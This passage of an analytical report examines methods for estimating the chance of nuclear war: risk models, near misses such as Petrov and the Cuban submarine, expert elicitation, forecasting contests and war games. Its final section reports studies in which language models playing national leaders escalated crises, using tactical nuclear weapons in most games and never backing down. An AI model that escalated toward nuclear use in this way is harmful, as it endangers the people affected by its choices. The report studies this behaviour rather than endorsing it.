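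According to a notice on the preprint, the published article differs significantly from it, partly because many details moved to the supplement. But in the journal's Russian translation of the published article, Barrett and colleagues give the same means, medians and ranges as in the preprint, and the same effects for the two safety measures they tested.

### Moving submarines and lowering alert

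One of those measures would keep each country's missile submarines far from the other's coast. A missile fired from nearby leaves almost no time to check a warning. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved when time runs out is

e^(−*w*/*y*)

where *w* is the time available for the decision and *y* the average time that operators need to resolve an alarm. Their most likely value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. If a Russian leader has 16 minutes, their most likely figure for a land-based missile during a crisis, about 1% of alarms remain unresolved. For a missile from a nearby submarine, their most likely decision time is practically zero, so nearly all of them do.

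The other measure would take nuclear forces off high alert half the time, without the opponent being able to tell when. The table gives the median yearly probability of inadvertent war in the main version of the model.

| Measure | Neither country adopts it | One country adopts it | Both adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving submarines away | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lowering alert half the time | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

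The result for lower alert follows almost directly from the model's assumption that no launch can happen during the hours of lowered alert. The submarine result depends more on the model's structure, particularly how alarms and decision times interact. Both comparisons are more reliable than the totals, as with the better sensor in the earlier missile example.

In the model, the average probability that leaders launch on an alarm that reaches them is one in three in calm periods and one in two in crises. If the true rate were 1% in both, the mean risk would fall from 2% a year to roughly 0.05%, or about one war every 2,000 years. The historical record does not rule this out. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious at this step, and they advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to specific values.

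They also checked the model against history. After 37 years without an inadvertent war, a yearly probability above about 8% is hard to defend at 95% confidence. A mean of 2% passes this test, but a mean of 0.002% would too.

### Why fewer false alarms barely reduce the estimate

When Barrett and colleagues lowered the assumed rate of false alarms, the estimated risk fell by less than they might have expected. They traced this to the step at which officers decide whether to take an alarm to the president. The model estimates the probability that they do so with the zero-event formula, setting *n* to the number of Threat Assessment Conferences held so far. A lower alarm rate makes *n* smaller, which raises the estimated chance that officers will take the next alarm to the president.

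With two alarms a year for 37 years, all 74 of which stopped short of the president, the mean chance that the next one reaches the president is 1/76. The expected number reaching the president each year is therefore 2/76, or about 0.026. With only one alarm a year, the mean chance would be 1/39, and the expected number would again be about 0.026. Halving the number of alarms cuts the estimate by less than 3%, because the estimate depends almost entirely on how many years have passed without an alarm reaching the president.

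Better sensors can still reduce the risk. Barrett and colleagues varied the alarm rate for the whole period from 1975 to 2012, so their result applies if analysts have misjudged past rates. A new sensor that halved the number of alarms from tomorrow would not change the record of 74 survived alarms, so the chance per alarm would remain 1/76. The expected number of alarms reaching the president would fall by half.

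The count at the same step is questionable, because the formula is based on no alarm ever having reached a leader, yet the Norwegian rocket is counted elsewhere in the model as an alarm that did. Counting it here too would double the mean chance at this step.

### Hellman's use of near misses

Martin Hellman of Stanford University looks for evidence in how past dangers unfolded. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. The coin came up tails 66 times between 1955 and 2021, which reveals little about the chance of heads. But if the coin sometimes wobbled on its edge before falling, meaning that war came close that year, that is a sign of danger.

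His example of this reasoning is the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. In that crash, a tire burst, debris pierced a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concordes had previously suffered 57 tire failures, six of which pierced a tank, so the chance of a pierced tank after a burst tire was about 10%. No Concorde had yet caught fire and crashed this way, but engineers could have estimated the chance of fire using data from other aircraft.

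Hellman applies the same approach to nuclear incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the submarine's crew, the captain ordered the torpedo armed and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests a probability of about 25% that the submarine would have used the weapon, because one of the two officers involved wanted to.

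Hellman's other example is from June 1999, when NATO troops were entering Kosovo and Russian troops held the airport at Pristina. The British general Mike Jackson refused an order from the American general Wesley Clark, telling Clark that he was not going to start a third world war for him. Hellman puts the chance that Jackson would have shared Clark's view at 50%, again because one of two officers held it. This is only the probability that the order would have been carried out. Hellman notes that an analyst would still need the probability that carrying it out would have led to combat and a full crisis.

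### What two officers can tell an analyst

A count of one out of two is very weak evidence. With a uniform prior, one officer in favour and one against give a mean of 50% and a 95% range of 9% to 91%. If neither officer had favoured using the weapon, the zero-event formula with *n* = 2 would still give 25%, the same as Hellman's estimate for the submarine.

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) compare two accounts of the incident. In one, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo readied, and the launch may have been narrowly averted when Vasili Arkhipov refused to permit it. In the other, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but Savitsky never wanted to fire and the submarine was never close to launching.

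Even if the facts were certain, incidents like these would make a poor sample, because they become famous when one person is ready to act and another prevents it. Suppose, for illustration, that only 1 officer in 100 would ever favour using the weapon. In about 2% of tense encounters involving two officers, exactly one of them would be in favour. If historians recorded only those encounters, an analyst would find that half the officers were willing, although the true figure was 1%. The Concorde data don't have this problem because they also include the burst tires that did not pierce a tank.

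The officers were also answering different questions. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, written in 2020 for the National Academies' study of nuclear risk, Hellman reports Clark's reasons for the order. Clark wanted to avoid shooting down Russian transport aircraft later, and expected the Russians to back down when NATO showed determination. Because he was betting that the conflict would not escalate, his order is weak evidence that half of all generals would risk a war.

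One person's decision can largely determine an estimate. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning bunker, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he had no hard evidence. Lundgren counts this as a mistake by the Soviet command, arguing that its error-prone equipment and procedures should have led Petrov to report a real attack.

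Lundgren's arithmetic shows how much this classification matters. He counts a false missile warning as five units of risk, a lesser mishap during a crisis as one, and a lesser mishap at other times as half. The mishaps since 1945 total 100 units and include only one mistake, the Petrov incident. Lundgren starts from a prior equivalent to half a mistake in five units, so the estimated chance of a mistake per unit is 1.5/105, or 1.4%. Without the incident, it would be 0.5/100, or 0.5%. He then multiplies by his own estimates of how likely each mistake would be to cause a war, such as 30% for the Petrov incident.

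Lundgren puts the probability that a mishap would have caused a nuclear war during the Cold War at 34.9% with the Petrov incident included and 14.6% without it. Keeping the incident but treating Petrov as an officer who did his job correctly would lower the chance per unit to about 0.5%, almost the same as leaving the incident out. More than half of the estimated risk therefore depends on how Lundgren classifies Petrov's decision.

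Lundgren's model also shows the effect that Barrett and colleagues found with false alarms. In 1983 Soviet leaders may have misread a NATO exercise called Able Archer as cover for an attack, and Lundgren counts the episode as three false warnings. Removing them reduces his estimate only from 34.9% to 33.2%, because it leaves fewer chances for a mistake but also fewer survived trials, which makes each remaining mishap look more dangerous.

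### The route to 1% a year

Hellman's best-known estimate of the risk of a major nuclear war is about 1% a year. His first estimate, in 2008, was about 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He multiplied the probabilities of successive steps along one path to war, and he called the result a lower bound because it covered only that path.

Hellman now prefers a simpler argument that relies on fewer numbers. A 10% annual risk of nuclear war is almost certainly too high, because the chance of getting through 60 years without one would be less than 1 in 500. A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low to him, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a nuclear war became likely. One crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis in 66 years implies about 15 in 1,000 years, and Hellman thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. This leaves an estimate of 1% a year, with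 a range from about 0.3% to 3%.

The upper limit is simple arithmetic, but the lower limit depends on how likely a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis is to end in war, and the people who managed that crisis disagreed widely. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at 1 in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a risk of 0.5% to 0.8% a year, which falls within Hellman's range. Bundy's odds imply about 0.015% a year, far below the lower limit. For such crises to produce a risk of even 0.1% a year, each would need about a 7% chance of ending in war.

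Hellman also reports informally polling about 1,000 people over ten years. Most agreed that 10% was too high and 0.1% too low. Their agreement shows that his limits seem reasonable to many people, but these people had no more launch decisions to learn from than he did.

Barrett and colleagues checked their model by comparing its median of 0.9% with Hellman's 1%. They noted that the two should not match exactly, because his figure covers every route to nuclear war and theirs covers only false alarms. The two estimates are also not independent, because the model took its crisis rate from Hellman. Both are close to the result of the zero-event formula, which uses only the number of years without nuclear war and no information about Petrov or the submarine. For 66 years without a war, the mean annual probability is 1/68, or 1.5%, under the uniform prior and 0.7% under the Jeffreys prior.

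The estimate can change quickly with events. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war in Ukraine to playing it once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk rises from about 1% to 17%. At the higher rate, there would still be a 58% chance of three years without a nuclear war, so a few years without one barely test the estimate.

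### A model without numbers

Baum and Barrett, who helped build the 2013 model, later worked with de Neufville on a model of all the routes to nuclear war. They describe the decision to launch in terms of an inclination and a threshold. The inclination is how strongly a state, or the person with authority to launch, wants to use nuclear weapons at a given moment. The threshold is how strong that desire must be before they act. Tension and false alarms raise the inclination. The threshold depends on factors such as leaders' attitudes, the international norm against nuclear use and the availability of other weapons.

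An attack happens when the inclination exceeds the threshold. Outsiders know neither level, so they have to treat each as a spread of possible values and estimate the chance that the inclination is higher. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the inclination averages 20 and the threshold 60, and that each independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The probability of an attack is then about 1 in 430. If a crisis doubles the average inclination to 40, the probability rises more than 30-fold, to about 1 in 13.

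This helps explain why analysts can learn so little about crises from quiet years. It also lets an analyst describe changes in a leader's attitude, which neither the zero-event formula nor a count of near misses can do. But nobody has a scale for measuring inclination, and a small change in the assumed averages or spreads would greatly alter the result.

The full model has 14 interrelated scenarios. They differ in whether a state means to strike first or believes it is retaliating, whether a conventional war or a lesser crisis comes before the attack, and whether the escalation is intentional. Some begin with a false alarm and others with a nuclear explosion outside war, such as one set off by terrorists. Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war, perhaps the largest such collection at the time.

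They then declined to calculate a probability. They judged that any estimate would need considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong, because it would depend on how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. An analyst can still use the list to check whether a model has left out a route to war that events have already partly followed.

### How close did the incidents come?

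To illustrate the disagreement, Baum and colleagues cite Lewis and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had.

Much of the dispute is over how to interpret cases in which someone stopped a dangerous sequence of events. Petrov's report can be read as evidence that the Soviet system caught its own errors, or that it depended on one officer's willingness to ignore his instruments. Opinion on Able Archer is also divided. Hellman cites Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, who called it potentially one of the most dangerous episodes of the Cold War, and the Harvard scholar Mark Kramer, who dismissed such claims as a myth. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* lists incomplete information, inappropriate acts by subordinates and missteps among the things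 that could have escalated the Cuban missile crisis, but treats it as arguable whether these incidents are a basis for inferring the risk.

The absence of a war does little to settle the matter. Suppose that each of 60 incidents had the same chance of causing one:

| Chance of war per incident | Chance of no war in 60 incidents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 94% |

The historical record makes an average probability of 10% very hard to believe. But the record is less than twice as likely under an average of 0.1% as under 1%, and that tenfold difference is enough to separate a serious yearly risk from a fairly small one. To choose between them, researchers have to examine who had authority to fire in each incident, what they believed, and what other checks remained.

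In a study of nuclear risk case studies, Bennett writes that secrecy leaves the list of known close calls biased and incomplete, and that the true number is presumably higher. He thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk, but that case studies cannot give precise estimates. In a model that counts survived trials, a newly declassified incident would not necessarily raise the estimate, because it would count both as another occasion of danger and as another on which nothing happened.

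Even if every archive were open, the record of near misses would have another bias, because only survivors can study it. Any observer will find that no past incident led to a war that killed everyone, however likely such a war was.

Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, which limits this bias without removing it. Lundgren considers a war followed by a nuclear winter that kills 80% of the world's population. If such a war happened in half of all possible histories, then for every 100 people alive in a history without the war, 20 would be alive in a history with it. So 100 of every 120 people, or 83%, would find no nuclear war in their past, even though the chance of one was 50%.

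Analysts disagree about how to correct for this. Lundgren treats the absence of war as ordinary evidence and holds that his estimates take full account of it. Someone who thinks observers should take their own survival as given would treat the years without war as weaker evidence of safety. Near misses are less affected, because an incident that stops early leaves witnesses whether the underlying risk is high or low. But the record still omits the incidents that would have revealed the most about the danger, those that nobody stopped.

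## Can experts, forecasters or war games supply the number?

When analysts cannot estimate a probability from the historical record, they can question specialists, run forecasting contests, or put players in an imaginary crisis and watch what they choose. None of these methods directly measures the decision in the risk model, because specialists give opinions about what a leader would do and players make choices that have no deadly consequences.

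### Combining expert opinions

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. Without such a procedure, a group tends to follow its most senior or most talkative member.

In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In an early trial by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs would be needed to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but their estimates moved much closer together over five rounds. Such convergence may mean that the experts learned from one another, or only that the outliers gave in.

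The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets the experts talk to each other. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The group then sees the answers without names and discusses them, mainly to share evidence and to find out whether people have read the question differently. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these without requiring the experts to agree.

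Both methods usually give each expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method, often called the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, the expert gives three values that the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest values, and one above the highest.

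Suppose expert A's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, while expert B's are 6, 4, 4 and 6. With *N* for the number of questions, *s* for the observed share in each range and *p* for the expected share, the analyst calculates

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

which comes to 1.8 for A and 30 for B. A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) converts these into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is 62% for A and about 1 in 700,000 for B, and it serves as the calibration score. The analyst multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and the product sets the expert's weight. B is so overconfident that B's answers would count for almost nothing.

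The rule for combining experts' estimates can matter more than the choice of experts. Suppose three experts put the probability that a leader would launch on a convincing false alarm at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. In the earlier missile example, such an alarm reaches the leader once in 1,000 years.

| Rule for combining the answers | Combined estimate | One launch about every |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 1% | 100,000 years |
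| Geometric mean (the cube root of the product) | 1.4% | 70,000 years |
| Arithmetic mean | 10.4% | 10,000 years |
| Test-based weights of 70%, 30% and 0 | 0.37% | 270,000 years |
| Test-based weights of 0, 20% and 80% | 24.2% | 4,000 years |

The highest answer almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean, while the median would be the same whether that answer were 3% or 90%. If the experts are weighted by their performance on a test, the result depends on which expert did well on it.

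Weighting experts by performance seems to help where suitable tests exist. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. But nobody has a set of past launch decisions on which to test nuclear strategists, as volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions. Strategists could be asked about missile ranges or the dates of old crises, but knowing the field may have little to do with being able to predict what a president will do. AI risk modelers have a similar problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists among the obstacles to one kind of model.

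### What experts have estimated for nuclear war

In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. No attack came, but the ten-year estimate implies a chance of about 2.2% per year, and at that rate there was a 64% chance of 20 years without an attack.

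Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger survey for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 nuclear specialists, 41 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

| Group | Median | Range of the middle half of answers |
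|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The specialists' median works out to about 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' to 0.05%. Both are well below Hellman's 1% a year, though his figure has no 10-million-death threshold. The specialists and superforecasters did not differ significantly in their stated views on whether deterrence is fragile or whether a nuclear strike would bring retaliation, so differences over doctrine do not readily explain the fivefold gap between their medians.

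An earlier tournament produced a smaller gap in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about several kinds of catastrophe. The median estimate of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, was 8% among experts and 4% among superforecasters. Only 12 of the participants were experts on nuclear risk.

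Other surveys report the share of respondents who expect an event, which can be mistaken for the event's probability. In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries about the next ten years, and *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that 40% foresaw another world war. If those who foresaw a war each put the chance at 55% and everyone else put it at 5%, the average probability would be 25%. If the two groups put it at 90% and 40% instead, the average would be 60%. A risk model needs the average or, better, the full distribution of respondents' probabilities, and neither can be calculated from the share who answered yes.

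### Conditional estimates

Each step of a risk model needs a conditional probability, and Williams and colleagues collected many. They asked specialists and superforecasters how their forecasts of catastrophe would change if particular events happened by 2030. After a deliberate nuclear detonation other than a test, the median specialist's estimate would rise fourfold and the median superforecaster's 6.7-fold. Multiplying the median forecasts of 5% and 1% by these factors gives about 20% and 7%. So a typical specialist thinks deliberate nuclear use would probably not lead to 10 million deaths. The middle half of the specialists' multipliers ran from 1.5 to 31.

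Conditional answers have to fit together. The median specialist gave China a 25% chance of invading Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by about 2.3. Someone who held both views and put the overall risk at 5% would have to put it at 11.5% with an invasion and 2.8% without one, since

(0.25 × 11.5%) + (0.75 × 2.8%) ≈ 5%

A third of the specialists and superforecasters (50 of 151) gave at least one set of answers that could not all be true or that contradicted their written reasons. Williams and colleagues removed those answers, which were less than 5% of the total.

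Most of the questions will stay open for years, so Williams and colleagues also asked the participants to predict the median specialist's answer, and scored those predictions. In earlier research, forecasts obtained this way could be as accurate as forecasts rewarded for matching real outcomes. But the score measures how well someone predicts expert opinion, and the experts may share a mistake.

### Long-range forecasts that have come due

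A few long-range forecasts of government decisions are old enough to check. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of experts and well-informed non-experts which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

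The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. When experts put the chance that a country would go nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-experts, so they were not just giving high probabilities more often.

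This is some of the best evidence that experts can predict what governments will choose decades ahead. But it comes from only 15 expert forecasters (4 in 1988 and 11 in 1997), and the countries that became nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and North Korea, had been working towards it for years. On questions about secession and border changes, specialists did no better than non-specialists, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

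The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while non-experts gave 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the experts scored better. But when an event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast scores best, and a forecast of 0% would have beaten both groups. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first decade, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts.

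They recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes a forecaster for giving a very low probability to something that then happens. If the catastrophe happened, someone who had said 1% would lose 4.6 points and someone who had said 0.01% would lose 9.2, whereas their Brier scores would be almost identical. The original questionnaire could not have distinguished these two forecasts because it offered only steps of 10%. Zero made up 65% of the answers.

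### Forecasting each step of a crisis

Kwong, Bartoux and Acton asked forecasters for something closer to the branches of an event tree. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), they held three one-day workshops on conflict between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, including nuclear specialists, country specialists and expert forecasters. At each workshop they considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths and could climb through five levels:

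1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary attacks a US state with nuclear weapons.

The participants estimated the probability of moving from each level to the next and could add routes that skipped levels. They discussed how a crisis might unfold but kept their numbers private to avoid anchoring on each other's estimates.

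Their estimates differed enormously. For one of the China crises, the probabilities of reaching level 5 spanned 20 orders of magnitude. If that crisis began afresh every second, the average wait for an all-out nuclear war would be 11 seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

This is partly because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. Giving each of the five steps a 10% chance yields 1 in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while giving each step 1% yields 1 in 10 billion. Neither 10% nor 1% looks absurd for any single step. Kwong and colleagues mainly blame deep disagreement about how escalation works, rather than the forecasting method, though they also report that some participants struggled with conditional probability.

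The participants said that escalation was hard to predict, but their estimates implied that they were confident about its route. A crisis can pass through or skip each of the four levels below an attack on a US state, so there are 16 routes to such an attack. If all were equally likely, each would have about 6% of the total probability. On average, participants put 70% to 75% on a single route, but they disagreed about which one, with at least five different favourites for every crisis. In one North Korean crisis, a participant gave a 99.999% chance that an all-out war would come directly from the opening incident, while another was certain that it would come one level at a time.

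Expertise was unrelated to the estimates, so giving extra weight to nuclear specialists, country specialists or professional forecasters would not have resolved the disagreement. The estimates also varied too widely to show whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China.

Participants agreed more on some comparisons. Kwong and colleagues calculated how much the probability of all-out war would fall if any one step became 1% less likely. In a single chain, every step has the same effect, because cutting any step's probability by 1% cuts the product by 1%. If some routes skip the lower levels, the later steps matter more because more routes pass through them. On average, the last three steps had the largest effect. But participants often couldn't think of a practical way to make those steps less likely, and most of their proposals were probably ones they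 would have made before the exercise.

The early nuclear alert looked like a more promising event to estimate. The participants' numbers implied that, if the adversary put its forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance it would do so before the additional deaths reached 100. States have raised alerts in several past crises, so analysts have some history to compare with this estimate.

Governments already use estimates of this kind. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites, US intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The fear of nuclear use apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against it. Russia withdrew from the city before any encirclement, so the estimate cannot be tested.

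### What forecasting contests measure

Forecasting contests provide a test that the Kherson estimate never had, because hundreds of questions resolve within months and the organisers can score everyone on the same events. In recent contests, AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points.

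A statistical tie does not prove equal skill, and the human forecasters still had some advantages. Professionals took the top four individual places. A combined team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best bots, trailing the professionals by about 12 points per question.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI models probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Two months later, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Analysts can now get forecasts of roughly professional quality from AI, at least on questions like those in the contests.

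The contest questions differ from a launch decision because they come with company records, news reports and a history of similar events. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives as typical examples how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Robert de Neufville, who worked on the 2018 model of the routes to nuclear war and now works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the machines' main advantage is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis. They cannot use a base rate to forecast a leader's response to a convincing false alarm, because none exists.

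On some questions, forecasters can also use other people's knowledge, in the form of a market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably did better. Copying the price would have been a good strategy on those questions. But no market has priced enough nuclear crises for anyone to know whether its prices for them are accurate.

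A risk model for nuclear war may also need estimates that hold for decades. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, as described by the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, but even 300 days is far short of decades. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes comparisons between bots and professionals because the questions are all short-term. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objection applies equally to evidence of human skill.

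Forecasts of rare events are the hardest to score. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked whether Russia or Belarus would detonate a nuclear device outside their own territory before September 2025. The question's 142 participants gave a final forecast of 1%, and the answer was no. A forecast of 0.1% would have improved the Brier score by about 0.0001. To reject 1% at 95% confidence, an analyst would need about 300 independent questions of this kind, all answered no. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, there would be a one-in-four chance of at least one yes.

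Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because a forecast of what a leader would do after some event can be checked only if the event happens. Forecasters at the Swift Centre gave an 11% chance of an American nuclear strike on Russia within 90 days of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe, which is very close to what a risk model needs. But if the detonation has a 1% chance of happening, organisers would have to ask about 100 questions with equally unlikely conditions to score one, on average.

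Even skilled forecasters disagree widely about these probabilities. In March 2022, eight people with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon during the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, another group put the chance of full-scale nuclear war in 2022 at 0.35% and thought the most likely cause was an accident or a false alarm.

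A better test of skill would use decisions that leaders make more often, such as retaliating for an attack, mobilising troops, raising an alert or signing an agreement. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) describes an early step, a project in which professional forecasters estimate the chances that measures to build confidence between states over AI and nuclear weapons will succeed. If forecasters beat simple base rates on hundreds of leaders' decisions, and kept their advantage when the decision was unusual, analysts would have more reason to trust their estimates for a launch.

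### Survey experiments and war games

Researchers can put people in a leader's position instead of asking them what a leader would do. In a survey experiment, each respondent reads one randomly chosen version of a scenario and states a preference. If preferences differ between versions by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what the researchers changed.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed a sample of Americans for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In the scenario, a war with Iran has stalled, and the president can either continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred to drop the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still preferred to when it would kill 2 million. In both versions, nearly 60% would have approved of the strike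 if the president had ordered it.

In the survey, raising the civilian death toll twentyfold reduced support for the strike by about eight percentage points. The survey is better evidence of the public pressure a president might face than of what a president would do, so using 56% as the probability that a president would order the strike would be a mistake. Respondents had minutes to answer, a fixed set of facts and no advisers, while a president could look for options that the questionnaire left out.

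War games come closer to the setting of a real decision, because players work in teams, argue and face opponents who respond. Reid Pauly used declassified records of games that American officials and strategists played during the Cold War. He reports in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) that these players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Together with the public's answers about Iran, this suggests that results depend heavily on who plays, although the scenarios and periods differ too much for a direct comparison.

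War games can also be run as experiments, as Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer did with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could attack the rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to such an attack. Vulnerable teams showed no tendency to fire early, although a common fear is that a government in that position would do so before it lost the ability to fire at all. They were, however, more inclined to automate launch decisions or delegate them to subordinates. Teams confident in their own cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

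An analyst can use a finding like this to decide which branches to put in a model and whether a new technology makes them more or less likely. It supplies a launch probability only if people choose in games as they would in life, which is doubtful. Players may be bolder because nobody will die, or more cautious because colleagues are watching. The game's designers also decide how quickly the crisis grows and what the options are. Each team produces only one independent result, so even a game with hundreds of players yields a fairly small sample.

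Researchers could test whether games predict decisions by running them on disputes that are still developing, recording the players' choices before the governments act, and comparing the two. The Carnegie Endowment suggests the easier step of having players estimate the probability of escalation during the game. Researchers could score these estimates within hours, because the opposing players make their choices before the game ends. This would at least show whether experienced people can predict one another under pressure.

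### Language models in the leader's chair

War games with senior officials are slow and expensive. A language model can play the same crisis thousands of times in a day, so it is tempting to use one in place of the officials.

The resulting rates depend heavily on the design. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run groups of eight imaginary nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London found nearly the opposite in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers in crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not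 have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's 21 games. Attacks on the scale of all-out war were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent's demands, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often provoked further escalation than retreat.

No government has used a nuclear weapon in any crisis since 1945, so a rate of 95% does not describe human leaders in the crises they have faced. The rate may reflect the severe crises Payne wrote and models that treat a nuclear weapon as one more option on a list of moves. Running more games would not help. If a model launched in 100 of 1,000 runs, the analyst would know its launch rate to within about two percentage points, but would still not know how far a president's rate differs from it.

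Comparing models with people in the same game is more informative. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts work in teams as American decision-makers in a fictional crisis with China, then had language models simulate the teams. The models and experts made broadly similar choices, but the models differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Results also depended on which model was used and whether it chose for the team directly or first wrote out the team's discussion. The simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious.

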